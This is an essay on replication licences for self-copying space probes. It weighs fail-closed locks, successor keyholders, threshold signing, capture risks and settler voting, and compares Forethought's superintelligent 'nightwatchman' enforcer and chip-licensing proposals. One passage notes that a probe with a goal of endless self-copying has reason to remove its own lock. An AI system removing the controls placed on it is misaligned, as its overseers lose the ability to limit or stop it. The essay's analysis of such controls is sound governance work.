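Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes equipping each probe with an enforcer that would make sure people respect property, do not destroy the universe and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The enforcer would also stop any probe from leaving a settled system without a copy of it. The proposal concedes that this is "a lock-in event", but suggests that it may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe. The enforcer would monitor people's actions continuously, whereas a replication licence applies only when a machine is about to be copied. A keyholder could combine the two by signing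 only blueprints that include the enforcer. *Probability of s-risk*, a forum post, goes further and describes a scenario in which identical governing systems with virtually unalterable values accompany every settlement mission.

Even a short list of bans is hard to write. Rules that are too broad or too hard to update could shut off moral progress, and someone will find a way round rules that are too narrow. The difficulty extends even to torture and slavery, which look like the easiest things to ban. A comment on *ai 2040 plan a*, a proposal for managing advanced AI, notes that the plan's own supplement on space treats defining them as a hard problem, which depends on questions such as what exactly makes an experience negative. Even after a signature fixes the wording of a ban, somebody still has to decide whether a particular machine is suffering.

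### The case against binding later generations

The main argument against fixing any values permanently is that early values are likely to be wrong. Most governments in 1700 would have written permanent rules that allowed slavery. The risk of error also grows with the number of rules. If each rule has an independent 90% chance of being right, a list of three has a 27% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a list of ten has a 65% chance. This supports a short list over a long one, but even a short list could make a mistake permanent.

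Mistakes in values may also be worse than mistakes in method. MacAskill argues that a somewhat faulty way of thinking about morality might correct itself and eventually reach the right view, while whoever holds a somewhat faulty moral view is more likely to want to preserve it. If lock-in is unavoidable, he would prefer open-minded, exploratory values to prevail. But in a passage from his book quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still. A keyholder could apply this by licensing probes that keep investigating moral questions and by remaining willing to sign what they come up with.

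A different objection applies even if the early values are right. In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" (they have the use of it during their lives). The dead, he wrote, have no powers or rights over it. He concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

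*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's answer. He wrote that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, they have a claim only to the earth in its natural state. In his view, people who benefit from improvements made by the dead have an obligation in return, which they can meet only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to those improvements.

An unsettled star system is in its natural state, so the origin has no special claim to it on either Madison's or Jefferson's view. The factory that the probe built there is an improvement, and the settlers would have nothing without it, so on Madison's view they owe the origin a debt. But debts are normally limited, and paying for a few probes seems too little to earn the obedience of 100 billion star systems for all time. Madison's argument might justify a condition on the first few generations of copies,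 or one that ends once the settlers have done an agreed amount of work in return.

In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, Jefferson wrote that a generation may bind itself for as long as its majority lives, after which a new majority may change every law and institution. He added that nothing is unchangeable except "the inherent and unalienable rights of man". This is close to the case for a short list of bans, but it does not help decide what belongs on the list. Jefferson also owned slaves, which is a reason not to let one generation decide.

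His 19-year limit is also impossible to meet more than 19 light years from the keyholder, even if the keyholder is alive and willing to listen, because any licence it sends will be older than the limit when it arrives. At 50,000 light years, everyone who approved the licence will have died before it arrives, unless the keyholder's members can live for more than 50,000 years.

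## What happens to expansion if the origin dies?

A licence can remain valid after everyone who approved it has died, but the keyholder must be alive to sign the next one. If the probes fail closed, meaning they stop copying when no valid licence arrives, the origin's death eventually ends the whole expansion.

### The last licences

Probes at the frontier would take a long time to detect the origin's death. Suppose every hop needs a licence on report, and the origin dies just after signing one for a probe 1,000 light years away. The fleet is the same as before, with hops of 10 light years, 100 years of building and a speed of 0.1*c*. The licence arrives 1,000 years after the death, and the offspring reach the next star 200 years later and report home. Their report would take 1,010 years to reach the origin, and a reply would take another 1,010 to come back. The offspring therefore cannot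 tell that anything is wrong until 3,220 years after the death, when no reply arrives. Without another licence, their line stops at that star, 10 light years beyond the probe that received the last one.

Advance licences keep a line going for longer. Take a fleet that leaves home with licences for 20 hops of 10 light years, and an origin that dies before signing any more. No line can get farther than 200 light years, which takes about 4,000 years. The Sun's neighbourhood has about 0.004 stars per cubic light year, so the number of stars within reach is

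(4/3) × π × 200<sup>3</sup> × 0.004 ≈ 134,000

or roughly a millionth of the Galaxy. The limit on copies would hardly matter. Even if each probe made only two copies in its whole life, 20 generations would produce about 2.1 million probes. Lines that take a winding route would stop sooner.

### Settlers left behind

Anyone living in those systems would still have working factories, but the assemblers would wear out, and a checking device cannot easily distinguish a replacement from an extra copy.

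Suppose a settlement has 64 assemblers when the licences stop, and each has a 1% chance per year of failing beyond repair. On average, the last one fails after about 470 years. Starting with twice as many would add only about 70 years, since about half of those still working fail every 70 years. On the earlier estimate, skilled settlers need 540 years to grow an unlicensed factory from a small workshop. If they started as soon as the licences stopped, they would finish about 70 years after losing their last assembler, though they could perhaps get by on their other machines until then.

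The origin could avoid this by allowing one-for-one replacement. The factory would unlock one new assembler whenever settlers handed in the checking device from a dead one. Settlers could cheat by handing in the device from a working assembler, but only if they had already found a way to run that assembler without it.

### How long might an origin last?

If the origin has the same chance *p* of dying in each century, its chance of surviving for a million years is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>. The last column of the table shows how far a fleet using licences on report would get within the origin's average lifetime, given the delays at each hop.

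| Chance of death per century | Chance of surviving a million years | Average lifetime | Distance reached in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 100,000 years | 900 light years |
| 0.01% | 37% | 1 million years | 3,100 light years |
| 0.001% | 90% | 10 million years | 9,900 light years |

Living ten times as long takes the fleet only about three times as far, because the wait for each licence grows with distance.

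Assuming a constant risk of the origin dying may be too pessimistic. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that natural disasters large enough to threaten civilization are rare, and that they cause worldwide damage mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for a few years. A well-prepared society run by AI could survive on other sources of energy. But this argument assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and an origin with serious rivals would be less secure.

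The question also concerns the survival of an institution, which need not include any people. An automated keyholder might go on signing licences for millions of years after its makers had died out, and the probes would operate as before.

### What silence could mean

A probe that receives nothing cannot tell whether the origin has died or is refusing its request, whether someone is jamming the signal, or whether the transmitter has broken down.

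Britain lost a transmitter of this kind in September 2026. The emergency system for ordering its nuclear-armed Trident submarines to retaliate used a tethered balloon to lift a 1,500-metre antenna. Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, reported that the balloon broke up during a trial and that the Ministry of Defence would not say whether the cause was weather or sabotage. According to Edwards (2026), in *Ministry of Defence under pressure on Trident balloon accident*, the ministry's refusal to comment encouraged speculation about a Russian drone. A submarine that relied on that link alone would have received no signal, even though Britain still existed.

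Refusal is the easiest cause of silence to rule out, because a living keyholder can send a signed "no". Distinguishing a transmitter fault from the origin's death takes much longer. Suppose that in any century the transmitter has a 1% chance of failing and the origin a 0.01% chance of dying, and that engineers fix half of the outstanding faults every 100 years. When silence begins, a fault is 100 times as likely as death. After 700 years the two are about equally likely, and after 1,000 years death is ten times as likely. The possibility of jamming makes a long silence weaker evidence of death, because a jammer may never stop.

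The probe could also look for other signs that the origin is still alive. Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* cites a 2002 book review that says commanders are supposed to check whether the BBC's *Today* programme is still on the air. Ordinary broadcasts aren't signed, though, so a rival could fake them.

### Always and never

The origin must decide before launch what the probes will do if they hear nothing. Designers of nuclear command systems face a similar choice. Their weapons must always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. War on the Rocks credits the name "always/never dilemma" to Feaver, whose *Guarding the guardians* (1992) is about civilian control of American nuclear weapons.

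Measures that help with one half of the dilemma can worsen the other. In the Senate testimony *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explained that if a first strike could leave a country unable to retaliate, its enemies would have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. Giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch would reduce that incentive but make an unauthorised launch more likely.

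Probes raise the same problem that Feaver described in another context. If they fail closed, meaning they stop copying without a licence, a rival civilization that wants the same stars can halt the entire fleet's replication by destroying one keyholder. If they fail open and keep copying without a licence, anyone whose request the keyholder has refused has a reason to silence it. That could include settlers, or a faction at home that wants unlimited expansion.

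Failing open is probably the more dangerous default, because settlers can silence the origin without attacking it. If the lock opens after 1,000 years of silence, they can switch off their own receiver and wait, which reduces the origin's veto to a 1,000-year delay. Probes with broken receivers would also be able to replicate, and they may have other faults.

Failing closed would also give settlers facing an endless halt a strong reason to remove the lock. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand.

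Britain addresses the always/never problem with letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. Forces News lists four possible instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or join American or Australian command. Gower, a retired rear admiral who once oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that a commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks. An enemy cannot count on escaping retaliation by destroying the government, because the letters might order it.

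Britain's letters of last resort work because its missiles have no lock that needs a code from outside the submarine. Gower infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch. A probe with a replication lock is more like the American weapons Feaver describes, which can't be used without a code. Sealed orders to keep replicating would be useless to the probe unless the licences were enclosed.

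The letters are also easy to replace. Pashby notes in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that in 2026 Britain was getting its sixth prime minister in ten years. If each keyholder served 50 years, a letter to a probe 50,000 light years away would arrive after its author had been followed by about 1,000 others.

### A lock that closed by accident

A system that fails closed can shut down even when nobody has died or attacked it. This happened to the add-on system in Mozilla's Firefox browser in May 2019. Since 2015, Firefox has required a valid digital signature on every add-on, such as an ad blocker. Mozilla keeps its most important signing key, the root key, offline and uses it every few years to sign an intermediate certificate, which gives permission to sign on the root's behalf until a set date. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox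 Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May. Firefox rechecks add-ons about once a day, so working add-ons stopped over the next 24 hours.

Almost all Firefox add-ons stopped working for millions of users when an intermediate signing certificate expired. Mozilla knew the expiry date and had generated a replacement certificate, according to Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019). But the teams that ran the signing systems believed that browsers did not check the dates on signing certificates. The browser teams knew that Firefox ignored the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, and may not have realised that it still checked the date on the intermediate one. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) adds that the test plan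 did not cover how the browser would behave on future dates.

Mozilla first told browsers to stop rechecking signatures. An engineer drove to the secure site that held the root key, and after a few failed attempts the team produced a new certificate. It had the same name and public key as the old one, so existing signatures became valid again. Mozilla sent it out inside an add-on signed with the new certificate. The fix shipped in less than nine hours and took another six to twelve hours to reach most users. The fix could not reach some very old versions of Firefox, and some people lost data.

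The problem recurred on a smaller scale when the root certificate expired on 14 March 2025. Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned that add-ons would stop working in older versions of Firefox, and then reported a bug that also affected some older add-ons in updated versions.

The 2019 repair depended on living people who could reach the key in a few hours and send out new code. Probes with a dead origin would have no such help, so their designers would need to be more careful about dates. An expired licence should block new copies but never switch off an existing machine. Engineers should also test the checking device with its clock set far into the future, as Saint-Andre and Miller recommend for Firefox.

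### How bad is a permanent halt?

Whether it matters that expansion stops at 134,000 stars depends largely on the value of lives that never begin. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposes that an average star could support about 10 billion people. At that density, the Galaxy's 100 billion stars could hold 10<sup>21</sup> people at a time, while the 134,000 stars could hold only about 10<sup>15</sup>.

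Bostrom distinguishes between settling space late and never settling it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years to someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible. For that person, letting the origin's death permanently stop expansion would be one of the worst possible mistakes. The loss would be smaller if another civilization used the stars instead. Bostrom acknowledges that the larger a region is, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled parts of it first.

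Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, which puts obligations to people who exist, or will exist, ahead of creating new people. Someone who holds it would worry about the settlers with worn-out assemblers and care much less about the stars left unsettled. Those stars would matter more if people alive now might live long enough to benefit from expansion, and he thinks there is a non-negligible chance of that.

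Some people might welcome the halt. Forethought warns that a misguided or malevolent civilization could cause suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. If the chance per system is one in ten million, the figure invented earlier, about 10,000 systems in a fully settled Galaxy would become places of mass torture, while the halted fleet would have about a 1.3% chance of containing one or more. The halt is then good if one place of torture outweighs 10 million flourishing systems. Most people would probably reject that ratio. But if the chance per system were one in a thousand, the ratio would fall to 1,000 to one, so disagreement about the halt is partly disagreement about the real odds.

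### Naming a successor

A successor is a second keyholder, with its own signing key, that takes over when the first keyholder dies. The first must arrange this beforehand by signing an instruction for the probes to accept the second key.

The internet's naming system has been replacing its most important key in a similar way. ICANN, which coordinates the system, published a new root key in January 2025. Under the automatic update process, the computers that look up addresses must observe a new key for 30 days before trusting it. More than 95% of those that report back had adopted it ahead of the planned switch on 11 October 2026. ICANN could therefore check adoption before retiring the old key, but a keyholder would need 100,000 years to do the same with probes 50,000 light years away.

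A successor helps much more if the survivor keeps naming new ones. Suppose two keyholders each have a 0.1% chance of dying per century. If nobody replaces the first one that dies, the chance that at least one lasts a million years is only about 0.009%. If the survivor can set up a new partner within 200 years, the chance that the office lasts that long rises to about 96%. One of the pair would die about 20 times in a million years. Each time, the survivor would have about a 0.2% chance of dying before the new partner was ready, so the total risk of losing the office is about 4%.

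This calculation assumes that the two die independently. They should live around different stars, but a war between them could still destroy both. If such a shared disaster had a 0.01% chance per century, the office's chance of lasting a million years would drop back to about 35%.

An heir also has a reason to silence its predecessor or to falsely announce the predecessor's death. Gower says that British prime ministers may nominate deputies to take nuclear decisions after their death, but those deputies live in the same country and can find out whether the prime minister is dead. Probes could remove the heir's motive by accepting either key from the start. However, the two keyholders would then share power while both were alive, and a thief could steal either key.

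### Setting a date for freedom

An origin could also sign licences that leave probes permanently free to replicate without permission after a set date. The date would be the same whether the origin was alive or dead, so nobody could bring it forward by silencing the origin. If the origin died, expansion would then be delayed rather than permanently halted. On Bostrom's figures, a delay of 1 million years is no worse than an extra tenth of a percentage point of existential risk.

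The machines have to last until the date, though. Suppose that 134,000 systems start with working factories, and that half of the remaining systems lose them every 10,000 years. After 100,000 years about 130 systems would still have one, and a single working factory can restart the expansion. After 200,000 years the chance that any were left would be only about 12%.

Settlers might also tamper with the clock. The checking device could compare the clock with the positions of nearby stars, which shift noticeably over 100,000 years, but settlers could then feed the device's camera false pictures.

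Forethought suggests something similar for the enforcers it wants on every probe: they could switch themselves off once every reachable star system has been settled, and ideally once galaxies have drifted too far apart for a disaster in one to spread to another. It concedes that this would not prevent suffering. A halted fleet could not use that rule, because it would never finish settling the stars. Its enforcers would have to switch off on a set date instead, when the Galaxy would still be almost empty, and any runaway replication could then spread through nearly all of it.

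### Keeping a reserve of licences

ICANN has used a reserve of advance signatures. Trusted people from around the world normally meet every three months to produce the signatures that let computers check the top level of the internet's naming system. In early 2020, the pandemic stopped many of them from travelling. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without a new ceremony, checks would begin to fail in July and address look-ups would fail worldwide. The last resort was to ask operators everywhere to turn off the checks, which would have meant failing open by hand. ICANN saw a high risk that this would destroy trust in the system.

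Instead, ICANN arranged for seven people at a secure site in California to produce nine months of signatures at once, with others taking part remotely. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records the completed ceremony. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* notes that spreading the participants around the world normally reduces risk but caused the difficulty in this case.

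ICANN planned to hold the extra signatures itself and release them on the normal schedule. Doing the same for a fleet would not protect it against the origin's death, because signatures stored at the origin could be lost with everything else there. Signatures stored on the probes would survive, but the keyholder could no longer withhold them.

Doubling an on-board reserve from 20 hops to 40 would put about eight times as many stars within reach, but it would also let a faulty line of probes travel twice as far. Crossing 50,000 light years would take 5,000 hops. An origin that signed licences for that many hops in advance would have given up its veto over most of the Galaxy, and if the licences fixed the design, it would also have fixed the values in the blueprint.

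A much smaller reserve would be enough if there were also a successor. Suppose the keyholder normally sends each line new advance licences as the old ones run out, and a successor 50 light years away needs 200 years to take over. The last licence from the old keyholder and the first from the new one would have travel times within 50 years of each other, so the gap between their arrivals would be only about 150 to 250 years, even for a probe 10,000 light years away. Two spare hops, at 200 years each, would cover that gap.

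## Can the keyholder's power be divided or limited?

A successor can continue issuing licences after a keyholder dies, but having one does not stop a living keyholder from abusing the key. An origin could guard against abuse by splitting the key among several keyholders, narrowing what they may decide, requiring them to sign any request that qualifies, or letting settlers change the rules. Each of these limits reduces one danger but increases another.

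### Splitting the key

In threshold signing, a signature needs a set number, *k*, of a larger number, *n*, of separate keyholders. The small RSA example from earlier shows how several people can make one signature. The signing key there was 2753. Suppose one keyholder has the number 1000 and another has 1753, which add up to 2753. To sign the licence with fingerprint 2790, each raises 2790 to the power of their own number, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder. Then they multiply the results:

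2790<sup>1000</sup> mod 3233 = 1904

2790<sup>1753</sup> mod 3233 = 3177

1904 × 3177 mod 3233 = 65

Neither keyholder ever sees the whole key. A single keyholder would have produced the same signature, 65, so the probe's checking device needs no changes.

To let any five of seven keyholders sign, whoever creates the key can split it separately for each of the 21 possible groups of five. Each keyholder belongs to 15 of those groups and so holds 15 numbers. Four conspirators would lack at least one number for every group. (Practical schemes need only one number per keyholder.)

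Suppose that during each term of office, a faction has a 10% chance of capturing any given keyholder, which means controlling what that keyholder signs. If the captures are independent, the chance that at least five of the seven fall is

21 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 7 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.00018

or about 0.02%, compared with 10% for a lone keyholder. But if three refuse to sign, only four are left, so any three can block every licence. The table shows both dangers for different thresholds.

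| Signatures needed out of seven | Chance that captured keyholders can sign a licence | Chance that they can block every licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

A high threshold therefore makes misuse less likely and obstruction more likely. Honest keyholders can obstruct too, by disagreeing or by not answering.

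Even a 0.02% chance of capture per term is too high over a whole expansion. With 50-year terms, a faction would capture five or more keyholders about once every 283,000 years, or some 35 times in 10 million years. Requiring all seven signatures would cut the risk to two in a billion per year, still twice the limit calculated earlier. Choosing keyholders who are harder to capture would help more. If the chance of capturing each one were 1% instead of 10%, the five-of-seven scheme would be about 85,000 times safer.

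These figures assume that a thief has to start again each term. The keyholders can arrange this by regularly replacing their numbers with others that make the same key, such as 1200 and 1553 in the example. A thief who had stolen the old 1000 would gain nothing by stealing the new 1553.

### Keyholders who fall together

The calculation also assumes that keyholders are captured independently of one another. Suppose instead that each keyholder has a 5% chance of capture in nine terms out of ten, but a war raises it to 55% in the other. The average chance is still 10%, but the chance of losing at least five keyholders in a term is now 3.2%, about 180 times as high as before. Nearly all of that risk comes from the terms with wars.

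A common ruler is worse, because if five of the seven keyholders live under one government, a faction that takes over that government controls all five, and the 10% chance returns. Seven machines running the same program would share its flaws, so a trick that worked on one would work on all. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests countering random changes in AI systems' values by having many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question separately, then taking the majority view. A majority vote would not correct a flaw that all the systems had from the start.

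Placing the keyholders around different stars would keep any one police force, and most wars, from reaching them all. But if they were 50 light years apart, each question and answer between them would take 100 years. That delay would matter much more for probes near home than for a probe 10,000 light years away, which already waits 20,000 years for a licence and would wait only 0.5% longer for one such exchange. The distant probe could also send its report to all seven keyholders and combine the first five replies itself.

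### Signed licences for computer chips

Several recent proposals would make advanced AI chips run only with a renewable signed licence, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists chip licensing in three of eight proposals for international AI agreements. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) would scatter thousands of small circuits through each chip, each stopping part of its work unless the circuit has recently received a licence, but leaves open who should sign. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives that decision to a central authority. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) divides power among states. In its basic scheme, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign any change to the rules built into the chips, and smaller states could share one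 signature. The rules expire after a few months, but a majority can extend the current ones, so no single state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates joint cryptographic control of AI training by several parties as "speculative", because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen when one party doesn't respond.

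The chipmaker Nvidia objects to any built-in control that could disable its chips remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls a gift to hackers and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Splitting the key would make it harder to steal, but someone other than the owner could still disable the chips. Ansari thinks the main objection is political, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them, and notes that nobody has designed a shared version in detail. Milder measures also meet resistance, such as a bill before the US Congress that would require companies to verify where chips are. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a kill switch. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) still opposed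 the bill's mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips.

Probe licences could also distinguish between extending a rule and changing it. For example, three of seven keyholders could license more copies of an approved blueprint, while a new blueprint would need five. The probes would carry a different verifying key for each kind of licence. With the table's figures, the chance that captured keyholders could halt all copying would fall from 2.6% to 0.02%, but the chance that they could keep an old blueprint in use against everyone else's wishes would rise to 2.6%. Aarne and Petrie warn of a similar abuse, in which a few states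 agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for themselves.

They also point out that if everyone has to agree to a new restriction, the party most willing to take risks decides how safe the system is. A replication licence has the opposite effect because a signature gives permission, so if all seven keyholders must sign, the one least willing to take risks decides whether the probes may replicate.

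### Number and safety only

The origin could let keyholders consider only how many copies a settlement wants and whether those copies are safe, not what the settlers believe or how they govern themselves. This would reduce the danger of value lock-in and make it harder to demand tribute. It would also increase the danger of helping a cruel settlement spread, because a government that tortures its citizens may still make safe copies.

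Engineers could build part of this limit into the licence. They could divide the blueprint into a control section for the lock, counters and self-tests, and an open section for everything else. If the "Design" field covered only the control section, settlers could improve their drills or rewrite their probes' goals without asking anyone.

But a probe's goals affect its safety. A clever probe whose goal is to fill the Galaxy with copies of itself is dangerous even if its lock works perfectly on launch day, because it has a reason to remove the lock. Keyholders who take safety seriously would therefore have to examine the open section too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds a similar difficulty with AI chips, where approving each job that a chip runs may require substantial access to the algorithms. Once keyholders have read a blueprint's goals,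 they know a good deal about what its makers believe. They could then reject the blueprint because of the religion it expresses and claim that the problem was its counters.

A keyholder can press settlers to change their government without writing anything in the licence, by leaving a request unsigned until they do.

Someone therefore has to check that the keyholders stay within their remit. If the keyholders check themselves, settlers have only a promise, which on Pettit's view does not reduce domination. An inspector with a separate key could countersign acceptable licences and reject any that contained a forbidden condition. However, the inspector could not make the keyholders sign, and would be one more person able to block a licence.

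A screening office could do more about hidden motives. It would replace the settlement's name with a number and send the keyholders only the test results, the control section and the number of copies, so they couldn't identify a sect and punish it. But the office itself would have to examine the open section, so settlers would need to trust the office instead.

The most limited role for the keyholders would give them no veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that chip licensing could give an inspector visibility but no power to refuse. Under such a rule, a probe would report each copy before making it, so the keyholders would know roughly where the fleet was going, as far as light delay allowed. They could warn the neighbours about a runaway line of probes but not stop it from copying.

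### Licences owed by right

Keyholders with a narrow remit can still refuse a safe request. The origin could take away that choice by publishing criteria and requiring keyholders to sign any request that meets them, much as a town has to issue a building permit for plans that comply with its code. The criteria might allow two copies per star if the checking device has rejected a million test forgeries and the destination has no complex life.

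Binding the keyholders to a fixed list of criteria reduces the danger of favouritism but increases the danger from anything the list omits. Suppose the keyholders discover that dust from an approved drill slowly ruins checking devices. They would have to keep licensing the drill until someone changed the criteria. An emergency power to refuse would solve that problem but restore some of the discretion the criteria were meant to remove.

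If the criteria were instead exact enough for a machine to apply, the checking device could apply them itself under an advance licence, and the keyholders would have nothing left to decide. Aarne and Petrie doubt that rules for AI chips can be that exact, because the harm often depends on what someone does with the result of a calculation, which the chip cannot detect. It would be similarly hard for a probe's checking device to predict what the offspring will do.

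Settlers would also find it hard to prove that the keyholders had broken the rule. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the request, but not that the approval was fair. The calculation that turns 2790 into 65 gives the same result whether the keyholders studied the request, took a bribe or chose at random. If two settlements send identical requests and only one gets a licence, that licence is still valid, and the other settlement may have no evidence to show a court.

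One remedy is to make the keyholders sign their refusals too, with reasons, and publish every decision in a numbered log. Settlers could then look for patterns. Suppose the keyholders refuse 1% of requests in general but 10% of those from one sect. After 100 requests, the sect would have had about ten refusals instead of one, and the chance of getting that many at the general rate is less than one in a million. A single line of probes that makes one request every 1,500 years would need 150,000 years to make 100 requests, so settlements would have to pool their records.

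An appeal court needs its own key, since otherwise it can only order the keyholders to sign, and they may refuse. Suppose the court has five judges, any three of whom can issue a licence, and each judge, like each keyholder, has an independent 10% chance of capture. Blocking a licence would then require capturing three keyholders and three judges, which lowers the chance of a block from 2.6% to about 0.02%. But captured judges could also issue a bad licence, so the chance of a bad licence rises from 0.02% to about 0.9%. This is still better than letting any three keyholders sign, which gives the same protection against blocking but a 2.6% chance of a bad licence.

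An appeal to a court near the origin would double the wait, to 4,000 years for settlers 1,000 light years away. A court near the settlers would answer sooner, but they could pressure its judges more easily.

The origin could set a few permissions that no one can refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips whose rules have expired could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. For probes, the obvious candidate is permission to replace worn-out assemblers one for one. Keyholders could then stop a settlement from spreading but could not threaten to let its factory slowly wear out.

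### Votes for settlers

Criteria written at launch will contain mistakes that settlers will have to live with. The origin could give settlers a share of the keys as their numbers grow, which would reduce the danger of permanent rule by founders who no longer know or care what happens at the frontier. But if the new keyholders can change the rules easily, they may remove the protection against runaway replication.

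Suppose the seven founding keyholders add one settler keyholder for every 1,000 settled systems, each system counts as one probe, and a licence always needs five-sevenths of the votes. If the population triples every generation, the settlers have 6 of 13 votes after eight generations and 19 of 26 after nine, so in about 1,500 years they go from a minority to being able to sign licences without the founders. After 24 generations there would be 282 million settler keyholders.

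Votes based on population would also give any faction that wanted control a reason to replicate as fast as it could, which is the race that licences were supposed to prevent. Existing keyholders could influence who votes for their successors by allowing friendly lines to make more copies.

A slower rule would give all settlers together one vote for each tenfold increase in the number of systems. They would have 11 votes to the founders' 7 when the fleet reached 282 billion probes. A licence would then need 13 votes, so neither group could sign one without the other, and the founders could still block any licence.

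Regional offices with their own keys would give settlers more control and shorten the waits. An office 10,000 light years from home could answer a probe 100 light years from the office in 200 years, while an answer from home would take about 20,000. But each office would be another target. With 100 independent offices, each using the five-of-seven scheme, the chance that a faction captures at least one of them in a term is about 1.7%, nearly 100 times the risk for one office.

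The procedure for changing rules needs safeguards against being used to weaken itself. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report on how such chips might work, note that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. If four of seven keyholders can amend any rule on a fleet, those four can lower the number required for future amendments to two. The origin could forbid certain amendments, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to define an unfair rule precisely enough for a machine to reject it.

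They find a ratchet more feasible. Under it, the rules could only become more permissive, so settlers would keep any freedom they gained and no later keyholder could tighten the rules to impose a creed. But a mistaken relaxation would be permanent, and a single one may be enough to cause runaway replication.

A waiting period would be a milder safeguard. Suppose that a majority for abolishing licences exists in one century out of a hundred. If one vote is enough, the licences will last about 10,000 years on average. If the keyholders have to confirm the decision 1,000 years later, and opinion in the two centuries is independent, the average rises to about a million years. The waiting period would obstruct a lasting majority much less. If a majority favoured correcting an unjust rule in nine centuries out of ten, the correction would have an 81% chance of passing both votes at the first attempt.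 The settlers would still have to endure the rule for another 1,000 years, plus the time it took the new licences to reach them.

Settlers should also check how they receive their keys. The founders could divide the existing signing key again among a larger group that includes the settlers, without changing the probes. But the old shares would still make the same key, so any five founders who had kept theirs could continue signing without the settlers. Preventing this would require a new verifying key on the probes, and the founders would have to sign the blueprint containing it.

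## When is the safety worth the concentrated power?

Whether licences are worth their dangers depends partly on what an origin could do instead. Stone argues in *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026) that a galaxy-wide disaster becomes inevitable when space contains many actors who are each powerful enough to cause one and free to develop their own goals. Reducing their number, power or freedom to diverge would reduce the danger. A replication licence limits their number and, if it fixes the design, also limits how far they diverge. Other policies limit different factors, or none of them.

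### A guard on every probe

The most detailed alternative is the nightwatchman, an enforcer on every probe, which Forethought proposed in August 2026. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects property, enforces contracts and defends its people from attack. The nightwatchman would be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, enforcing a short code that protects property and forbids cosmic destruction and astronomical suffering.

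At its destination, the nightwatchman would make sure that nobody in the settlement could overpower it. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of any new superintelligence, and audit how settlers used computers and other resources. Any new superintelligence would have to share its aims or lack the means to interfere. The nightwatchman would copy itself onto every departing probe and block launches that broke rules against wasteful racing. Settlers could also ask it to enforce contracts with other star systems, which would help Earl and Andy keep their bargain. It might also collect taxes for shared projects such as defence against aliens.

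A nightwatchman's main advantage over a licence on report is that it is already in the settlers' system. Settlers at Tau Ceti would wait 24 years for a keyholder's answer, while a nightwatchman could inspect their probe and release it the same day. It would also detect settlers building an assembler from hand tools, which a licence cannot prevent. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler, who observes that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. A message to even the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years.

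Even the first dangerous probe would need a nightwatchman, because a settlement it founded might outrun or overpower any nightwatchman that arrived later. Forethought thinks that very slow probes, and probes that cannot copy themselves, could safely leave without one. Replication licences would also have to be in place before the first dangerous probe leaves.

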